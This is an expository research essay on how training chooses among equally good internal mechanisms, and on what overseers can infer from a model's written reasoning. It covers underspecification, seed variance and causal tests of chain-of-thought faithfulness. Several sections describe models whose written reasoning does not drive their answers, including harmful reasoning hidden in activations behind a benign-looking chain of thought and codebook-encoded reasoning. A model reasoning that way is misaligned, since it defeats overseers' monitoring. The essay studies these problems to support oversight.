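# How Training Chooses Among Internal Computations of Equal Loss, and What Overseers Can Infer

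## Why equal training loss does not settle what a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training automatically searches for parameter values that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The search is guided by a single score, the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss does not depend on how the network computes its outputs. Two trained networks can therefore have the same loss but different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Mechanisms with the same or nearly the same training loss are called loss-equivalent.

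This subject matters to AI safety mainly because some language models write out their reasoning. Overseers would like to read that reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer. Whether they can depends on which mechanism training produced, out of several with equal loss.

### Parameters, loss and the held-out test

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, such as an image or text, and $\theta$ is all the parameters. The dataset pairs inputs with the outputs the designers want. The objective is the loss $L(\theta)$, a number that shrinks as the model's outputs get closer to the wanted ones. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.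 Its loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model assigned probability 1 to every correct token.

The learning rule is some version of gradient descent. The parameters start at small random values. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

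$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A low training loss on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image-recognition dataset with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but necessarily did badly on new images because there was no pattern to learn. With the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones. This is why developers keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those,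 to distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised its examples.

The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, and statisticians model both as independent draws from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The test estimates the probability that a classifier $h$ errs on a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$, meaning that $h(x) \neq y$ for a new input $x$ with correct label $y$. Inputs that $\mathcal{D}$ never produces do not affect this probability, so the test does not measure how $h$ classifies them.

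Many parameter settings can reach the same loss, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. A more important reason is that there are often more parameters than the data can determine. Suppose a toy network with two weights outputs $(w_1+w_2)x$, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). In a linear model with $d$ weights and $n < d$ examples, the settings that fit perfectly, if any exist, form a space of at least $d-n$ dimensions. The image networks in the random-label experiment had far more parameters than training images.

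Large language models usually train on more tokens than they have parameters, and their loss never reaches zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. For these models, we should expect different internal computations to have nearly equal loss more often than exactly equal loss.

### Different things that "equally good" can mean

The settings (1, 1) and (100, −98) compute the same thing, so it does not matter which one training found. Other ties in loss matter more, and people often call two networks equally good without distinguishing three different situations.

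Two networks can give the same output on every possible input and still work differently inside. For example, one network could compute $a(b+c)$ by adding $b$ and $c$ and then multiplying by $a$, while another could compute $ab$ and $ac$ and add them. Someone who searched the networks' internals for the value $b+c$ would find it only in the first.

The best-known example from trained networks is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, though researchers dispute it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, a task with only 3,481 possible inputs, and reported two algorithms. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle. In the "Clock" algorithm, it adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points and works out which pair of opposite slices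 the midpoint lies in, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication. An ordinary small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) learned the Clock. Attention is the transformer component that mixes information between positions in the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed it at a constant value, the network learned the Pizza instead.

Even on that account, the outputs match only roughly. The Pizza's score for the right answer includes an extra factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, where $w$ is a constant set by the spacing of the numbers on the circle. This factor falls towards zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre. The network compensates by using several circles at once, so its top answers are right, but its confidence varies in a way the Clock's does not.

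Later work casts doubt on the contrast. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons together, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both architectures implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) takes a position in between: the neurons differ at a low level, but both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that training on one task yields different algorithms. It also shows that whether two mechanisms count as different depends on the level of description. For an overseer, the natural level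 is fairly coarse and concerns whether the part of the computation that a person can read feeds into the answer.

Two networks can also agree on everything in the training distribution and disagree elsewhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of using colour and softness to predict whether a mango at the Groningen market is good. To extend the example, suppose that the brown mangoes at this market are always the soft ones. A model that uses colour and a model that uses softness then make the same prediction for every mango sold there. They have the same training loss and held-out error, and a larger test sample from the same market would not distinguish them. They disagree only on mangoes from elsewhere whose colour and softness do not match in this way, such as a hard brown one or a soft green one. D'Amour and colleagues studied such cases, in which a training procedure can return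 either model, under the name "underspecification".

Finally, two networks with the same average error can make different mistakes. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10 of 1,000 test items may be wrong on the same 10, or they may have no mistakes in common and so disagree on 20. Two classifiers with error rate $e$ can disagree on up to $2e$ of the distribution, so this kind of difference disappears as the error goes to zero. While the error is above zero, the difference can still matter a good deal if one classifier spreads its errors evenly across patients and the other makes all of them on one kind of patient.

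Each of these situations calls for different evidence. Anyone who has the test set can find differing mistakes by comparing the two lists of errors. To find a disagreement outside the training distribution, someone has to think of the right new inputs. If the outputs agree on every input, only examining the internals can reveal a difference. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, the obstacle is complexity, which makes it hard to work out from these values what the network computes.

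### Writing the working without using it

A model can learn from worked examples, each consisting of a problem, some working, and an answer. Training scores the model on every token, so it has to learn to write correct working. It may then compute the answer from that working, or it may compute the answer directly from the problem while still writing the working. If the working in the examples is always right, both methods give the same answer every time, and the loss is identical.

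In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) study small models that learn to solve arithmetic expressions in steps. They point out that a model trained only on consistent examples could reach zero loss by taking its answer from the prompt, from the written step, or from a mix of the two. They call it stepwise reasoning when the answer depends on the written step alone, and skip-step reasoning when the model ignores the step and works from the prompt. Checking that the step and the answer are correct does not tell these apart, since both will be correct either way.

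This case does not quite fit any of the situations above. The two mechanisms give the same answer to every problem, so someone who sees only problems and answers cannot tell them apart. But the part of the computation that produces the answer takes both the problem and the working as inputs, and training covers only cases where the two match. When the working contradicts the problem, the mechanisms can give different answers, so an experimenter can learn something about which one the network uses by altering the working and observing the answer.

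The two routes have exactly equal loss only if the working in the training data contains no mistakes. Otherwise, one route will predict the answers better than the other. The model must also be able to solve the problem both ways. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, because the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it emits the next token. The direct route cannot solve a problem that needs more steps than that.

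A language model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Many current models are trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers instead of supplying worked examples. When the reward depends only on the outcome, different computations that produce the same answer earn the same reward, so equal reward does not determine which computation a model uses, much as equal loss does not. A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads the CoT and flags signs of harmful behaviour. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common to use a second language model as the monitor and to have it review an AI agent's actions, its CoT, or both. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internals. The UK AI Security Institute's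 *Technical primer* (2026) uses a similar definition that also covers how well an overseer can tell whether the system is working as intended.

An overseer cares which mechanism the model learned because the same text supports different conclusions under each. If the model computes its answer from the text, a mistake or a bad plan in the text helped produce the answer, and correcting it should change the result. But when the model computes the answer directly, an overseer can read text that is sensible and correct throughout and still learn nothing about what drove the decision. Korbak and colleagues note that where a model does not need to think out loud, harmful reasoning can take place in its activations (the values passing through the network) while the CoT looks benign. Monitoring may still catch some misbehaviour in such cases, but a clean CoT is not strong evidence of safety.

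This problem probably grows as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks no-CoT capability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and reports that it rises as base models get better at predicting text. The authors call it an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT. This seems to bear fairly directly on equal loss, because the more problems a model can solve without written reasoning, the more there are on which both routes are open to it.

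### What breaks the tie

Many sets of parameters can fit the training data equally well, but training returns only one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favour one of these solutions over the others. It can come from the architecture, the starting values or the update rule. Every learning procedure has some inductive bias, because the data alone do not determine the solution.

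Following Belkin and colleagues, Sterkenburg and colleagues use "inductive bias" to mean a preference among solutions that already fit the training data perfectly. This is easy to confuse with regularization, which accepts a worse fit in exchange for a simpler solution. Designers often regularize by minimising $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$ instead of the loss $L(\theta)$ alone, where $R$ measures how complicated the solution is (for instance, the sum of the squared weights) and $\lambda$ sets how much fit they will give up to make it simpler.

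The two-weight network shows the difference. Its loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. If the designer adds a penalty of $0.5(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, the best setting is (0.8, 0.8), and the network outputs 1.6 where the right answer is 2. The penalty makes the weights smaller but the fit worse. Without the penalty, if gradient descent starts from (0, 0) and takes small steps, both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay equal and end at (1, 1), which fits exactly. If it starts from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), which also fits exactly. The loss is the same at both endpoints, so the starting point and the update rule determine which one the network reaches. Machine-learning papers often call this implicit regularization, which is a slightly misleading name because the procedure doesn't make the fit worse.

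The choice is harmless here because both endpoints produce the same output for every input. Training a model that writes out its working may likewise produce either a model that uses the working or one that ignores it, and there is no general reason to expect the update rule to favour the one an overseer would want.

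## Underspecification: equally good models that behave differently

A random seed fixes the parts of a training run that nobody chooses deliberately, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Suppose developers retrain a model with a new seed, and the new model has the same test score as the old one but behaves differently in some other situation. The data and the test cannot have determined that behaviour, because both stayed the same. Much of the evidence that models with equal scores can behave differently comes from experiments of this kind.

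### What counts as underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with similar expected loss on the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For a model $f$, that expected loss is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

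where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of available models for which $R$ is close to its minimum. A pipeline that checks only $R$ has no basis for preferring one member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ to another, so arbitrary details such as the seed decide which one the developers get.

This is different from overfitting, which the held-out test exposes. Every model in $\mathcal{F}^*$ passes that test.

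Underspecification also differs from a plain mismatch between training and deployment data, in which the best-scoring model is the wrong one to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored it would probably have scored worse in training. Retraining with new seeds would not help, because training would favor using the ink whatever the seed. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that behaves well can score as high as one that behaves badly, and retraining may produce either.

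Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected, and the second to a peak with about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that its forecasts varied widely with the starting value of $D$.

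The idea predates deep learning. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect", after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In his example, a regression can use any 5 of 30 variables. That allows 142,506 combinations, and many of the resulting equations usually fit about equally well but imply that different variables matter. Breiman was concerned with what people conclude from a fitted model, which is fairly close to an overseer's concern.

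Later researchers used the name "Rashomon set" for the models whose loss falls below a chosen threshold. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, treat the Rashomon effect as almost the same as underspecification, except that the Rashomon effect does not refer to data from outside the training distribution.

### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues examined how often this happens in practice by retraining production-grade pipelines several times with a small change, usually only to the random seed. They confirmed that the ordinary test scores stayed nearly equal, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test misses, to see whether the results varied between models, whether the ordinary score predicted the variation, and whether the variation was more than sampling noise.

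In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score had no clear correlation with its score on the pixelated images. The wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, because the drop in average accuracy affects every copy and could have other causes. The spread also depended on the type of corruption, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when the researchers brightened the images instead.

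For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer that developers adapt to particular tasks with a second, shorter round of training called fine-tuning. They pretrained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, the 100 models' scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor walking to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking." They correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models and was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, so an accurate model did not need to rely heavily on gender. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same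 pretraining run clustered together, so some of the difference was apparently in place before fine-tuning began.

In an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen tested BERT for one specific shallow rule. They fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

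McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it only checks for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would get 50%, so even the best models had not simply mastered syntax. But later work suggests that the models had found at least two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that did relatively well on word-overlap sentences and the models that failed lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

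All 100 models failed on passive sentences (does "The student was stopped by the doctor" imply "The student stopped the doctor"?), with accuracies between 0% and 4%. This doesn't show that the training data required the failure, because a model that handled passives correctly could presumably have scored at least as well on the ordinary test.

### Training models to differ on purpose

Changing the seed is therefore a fairly weak way to look for alternative solutions. D'Amour and colleagues describe their own search as conservative, and Teney and colleagues observe that different starting points do not always give significantly different models. Teney and colleagues instead trained several models together and penalised them for similarity. Their penalty uses input gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$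 it is

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, which means that the small input change that most affects one model's output has almost no effect on the other's. Models could meet this condition just by responding to meaningless pixel noise, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary.

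On a dataset of questions about pictures, the method produced three models that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that developers cannot use in-domain performance to select the model that will generalize better to other data, unless they make further assumptions. More data from the same source cannot separate models that tie on it, so developers need something else, such as test data from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features ought to matter.

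Other researchers have suggested that in-domain scores are a reasonable guide, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger image models have improved on both ordinary tests and stress tests. This seems compatible with underspecification, because a trend across models with very different scores can exist without helping anyone choose between models whose scores are equal.

### Different internals at equal accuracy

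These experiments mostly compare behaviour, but whether a model uses its written steps is a question about mechanism. In their Clock and Pizza experiments on modular addition, Zhong and colleagues also varied a setting called the attention rate, $\alpha$, to move networks gradually between constant and ordinary attention. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

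where $J$ is a matrix of ones. At $\alpha = 1$ the network has ordinary attention, and at $\alpha = 0$ its attention is the same for every input. By their measures, networks with a high $\alpha$ mostly ran the Clock and networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly ran the Pizza, with a fairly sharp transition in between. All of these networks reached 100% validation accuracy. In wider networks the transition came at a higher $\alpha$, perhaps because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

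Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in a circle by Zhong and colleagues' standard. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. They downloaded one of the original networks of each kind and examined its first-layer neurons. In both networks, a group of neurons tuned to the same frequency arranged the inputs in a flat disc. These neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the Pizza. A different architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations, arranged the inputs on a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the disc is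 a linear projection of the torus and count both as one family of solutions.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) also found a single algorithm, but with differences in how networks implement it. The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same computation with angles on a circle, and none produced the Pizza. However, the number of neurons that carried the computation varied. Under a standard learning rule, the first layer had an effective count of about 154 neurons out of 256. When the researchers equalised the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, the count rose to about 254, with nearly the same training loss and a test accuracy of 97.6% instead of 99.8%. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more robust to having some deleted,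 while the more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast. The random seed had little effect on the neuron count.

A network's architecture and learning rule can change how it implements a computation with little effect on its accuracy, whether or not any of these networks run different algorithms.

### Do seeds matter less in larger language models?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small and old by current standards, and there is a good argument that the seed should matter less as models and datasets grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out that if language models could fit the distribution of text perfectly, they would all assign the same probabilities to the next token.

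They measured how much those probabilities differed between models trained from different seeds, using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a period early in training, the models became less alike even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models converged least on rare words, and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the".

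The models came from a larger set of ten runs per size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark accuracy was largely stable across this set, with two outliers among the fifty runs. Individual answers were less stable, with agreement between seeds of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because models this weak must often be close to guessing.

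A few studies have looked inside such models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that every seed of the 14-million-parameter model learned to work out the meaning of an ambiguous word along much the same path, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers from seed to seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of another small model and found largely the same overall structure, with some differences in how one part of it formed. Neither study tested whether one seed might use a written step that another ignores.

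The seed still matters in somewhat larger models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that which requests a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, an effect only slightly weaker at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million. Fine-tuning adds further variation. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

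A larger model can vary more across fine-tuning runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large on one task. Excluding noise from the finite test set, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.2 points for BERT-Base and 2.1 for BERT-Large. The difference may reflect unstable fine-tuning more than size.

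D'Amour and colleagues also tested a scaled-up image model, pretrained on a much larger image collection. Across 30 fine-tunings, its accuracy varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (a standard deviation of 0.8 points against 2.4) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 against 0.8). However, ResNet-50 got only 9% of the altered-contrast images right, so its accuracy had less room to vary.

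Scale probably makes training runs more alike on common inputs. There is much less evidence that it does so on unusual inputs, and any evidence is hard to get for the largest models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most language models are not available in versions trained from several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds, but its checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

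Even if the random seed turned out to matter very little for frontier models, the training data might still not determine which mechanism a model learns. Every run could reach the same solution because the architecture and optimizer favour it, much as all 100 BERT models failed on passives. For a model that writes out its working, agreement between seeds would suggest that training reliably leads to one route to the answer, but developers would still have to find out which one.

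## What it means for an intermediate step to be causally used

An intervention changes one part of a computation, such as a written step, and holds the rest fixed. A step is causally used if altering it changes the final answer in the way the step's content implies, not just in some way.

### One problem, two routes

Wang and colleagues trained small models to do arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Given the prompt 2×9−19, a model should write the step 18−19 and then the answer 96, since −1 and 96 differ by 97. Stepwise and skip-step models both do this, and their loss is zero if the training data contain no mistakes.

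Suppose an experimenter changes 18 to 30 and lets each model answer. The stepwise model works from the written step, 30−19, and answers 11, while the skip-step model works from the prompt and still answers 96.

To define the two formally, let $e_1$ be the prompt and $e_2$ the written step. The correct rule $f_1$ turns a prompt into a step, $f_2$ turns a step into an answer, and $f(e_1)=f_2(f_1(e_1))$ is the correct answer to the prompt. The model's own answer, $\hat f_2(e_1,e_2)$, may depend on both the prompt and the step. In Wang and colleagues' definition, a model is perfectly stepwise or perfectly skip-step if, with probability 1,

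$$\text{stepwise: } \hat f_2(e_1,e_2)=f_2(e_2) \qquad\qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat f_2(e_1,e_2)=f(e_1)$$

for every prompt and every step, including pairs that contradict each other. Error-free training data contain only pairs with $e_2=f_1(e_1)$, and for those pairs the two right-hand sides are equal.

Most models will fall somewhere between these extremes, so Wang and colleagues use two measures. Both replace the first number in the step with a random one from 0 to 96. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of test problems on which the model's top answer stays the same. It is 1 for a perfect skip-step model and about 1/97 for a perfect stepwise one, because the random number is occasionally the original. The interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) measures how far the model's probabilities for all the answers move:

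$$\text{IDS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test problems, $p_i$ is the set of probabilities the model gives the possible answers to problem $i$ after the step it wrote itself, and $q_i$ is the same after the edited step. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of 96 from 0.99 to 0.60 and raises the probability of 11 from 0.01 to 0.40. The top answer is still 96, so INR counts this as no change, but the divergence is about 0.46.

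Neither measure shows whether the new answer is the one the edited step implies. Wang and colleagues found that some models, when the prompt and the step conflict, spread their probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Such a model would tend to have a low INR and a high IDS, much like a stepwise model, even though it does not answer 11. To separate the two cases, the researchers also measured how close the model's answers were to the stepwise ones.

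### Correct, legible, informative and used

A step is correct if it follows from the prompt, legible if a reader can understand it, and informative if seeing it helps someone predict the answer. The skip-step model's 18−19 is correct and legible, and it is informative because working it out gives 96, but the model would have answered 96 whatever the step was.

A step can also be informative without being correct. If a skip-step model always wrote the first number one too high, it would write 19−19, and a reader who knew this could still work out that the answer would be 96. A stepwise model that mistakenly writes 17−19 will answer 95, so its step is wrong but causally used. This is a fairly good mistake for an overseer, because the visible error explains the wrong answer.

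A model can also use illegible steps. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning that they had rewritten with a codebook. The model was meant to rely on this text, which a reader without the codebook could not follow. They trained another version to write correct working even though the prompt already contained the correct answer. Liu and colleagues say that this working cannot contribute causally to the answer. That seems slightly too strong, because although the working is unnecessary, the model could still ignore the answer in the prompt and read it off its own working.

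### The common tests

Many later tests of written reasoning build on those in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

In one of their tests, the experimenters cut off the reasoning after each sentence and have the model answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four apparently made no difference. In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, and then the original model continues the reasoning and answers. In their example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The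 edit clearly affected the answer, although the model could not choose the 6% that the edit implied.

Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the text might help for some reason other than its meaning. They paraphrased it, in case the exact wording carried hidden information, and replaced it with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that a longer text allows. They found that reliance on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. They acknowledge as a basic limitation that they had no independent knowledge of how the model really reached its answers.

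Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activations, which lets them test steps that the model represents but never writes out. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the usual method, activation patching, with a grammar example. The experimenter runs the network on "The managers", records the activation of one component, and copies it into a run on "The manager". If the network now favours "are" over "is", that component helps determine the verb.

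Activation patching can mislead when it is used to test whether a model's answer depends on a written step. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on 2×15−19, records the activations where it writes 30, and copies them into the run on 2×9−19. If the answer changes from −1 to 11, those activations affect the answer, but the written number may not, because the network could already have computed 11 from the first prompt by that point. The experimenter can avoid this problem by recording the activations from a run on 2×9−19 in which the written step has been changed to 30.

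### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting or corrupting a step tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the answer would have been different without it. A step is sufficient if putting it in place would produce the answer. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* gives the standard probabilities for a possible cause $x$ and an effect $y$, where a prime means that the event did not happen and a subscript marks what the experimenter imposes. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) they are written as

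$$\text{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{PS}=P(y_x\mid x',y')$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, when both the cause and the effect happened, the effect would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that, when neither happened, adding the cause would have produced the effect. To test sufficiency in the modulo-97 task, an experimenter could keep the step 18−19 and change the prompt to 3×9−19. A stepwise model would still answer 96, while a skip-step model would answer 8.

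Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted these ideas to language models. They replaced one step at a time, regenerated everything after it, and removed steps that proved unnecessary. On grade-school mathematics problems, one version of the method cut the average number of reasoning steps from 8.1 to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The accuracy gain may not mean much, because the procedure checks the reasoning against the known answers. The reduction in steps suggests that the model did not need most of what it wrote. Yu and colleagues define necessity only for correct answers, so their measure does not cover steps that lead the model to a wrong answer. An overseer would care about those steps at least as much.

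Liu and colleagues' necessity score instead compares the probability of the model's own answer with its reasoning, $p_{\text{Orig}}$, and without it, $p_{\text{Nec}}$:

$$\text{Nec}=\frac{\log p_{\text{Orig}}-\log p_{\text{Nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{Orig}}+\log p_{\text{Nec}})}$$

The score is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.91 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. But it can mislead when both are close to 1. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 give about 0.82, even though the model hardly needs its reasoning.

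### Two routes at once

Necessity tests can fail when a network has redundant routes to its answer. Suppose a network computes 96 both from the intermediate step and directly from the prompt, and either route alone would be enough. The output stays 96 whether an experimenter deletes the step or corrupts the prompt, so each test taken alone suggests that the route it removed was doing nothing.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, which in the usual sense concerns causes that are not necessary for effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). Mueller argues that interpretability researchers will systematically miss such causes, because most of their methods are based on what would have happened without the component.

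*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, shows that editing only one copy of an intermediate result can make it seem that a model mostly ignores that result. The experimenters gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 three-digit additions with the working in a fixed format. For 111+435, the working includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", so 511 appears twice before the model has to produce 541. When the experimenters changed only the earlier copy, the next sum changed to match in 9.4% of problems. Changing only the later copy had this effect in 21.1% of problems, and changing both had it in 100%.

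*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports similar redundancy. After a single step was deleted, paraphrased or otherwise altered, models often recovered the answer from the remaining steps. Editing several steps together could help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Language models also tend to restate a deleted idea later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, regenerate the text until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning before they compare the answers.

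### An error that the model corrects

In Lanham and colleagues' error test, the model continues reasoning after the inserted mistake, so it can still correct the mistake. Kang and colleagues labelled 60 such continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong final answer in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer in other ways, such as adding a step that cancelled the error.

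Under Lanham and colleagues' measure, an unchanged answer is a sign that the model did not use its reasoning, so nearly all of these continuations would look unfaithful. Kang and colleagues object that a model that finds and repairs an error may well be using the text. Mueller describes a similar structure in an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, an inserted error can cause a correction that keeps the answer right, so the answer is the same as it would have been without the error.

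A correction is still ambiguous evidence because, as Kang and colleagues note, the model may already have worked out the right answer internally and be reacting to the mismatch. The next thing the model produces, before it has room for a correction, is clearer evidence. In the modulo-97 task, this is the answer itself, which comes straight after the step.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

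The design of some networks seems to prevent them from skipping the intermediate step. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores human-named concepts, such as "black wings", and another part uses only those scores to predict the label, such as the species of bird.

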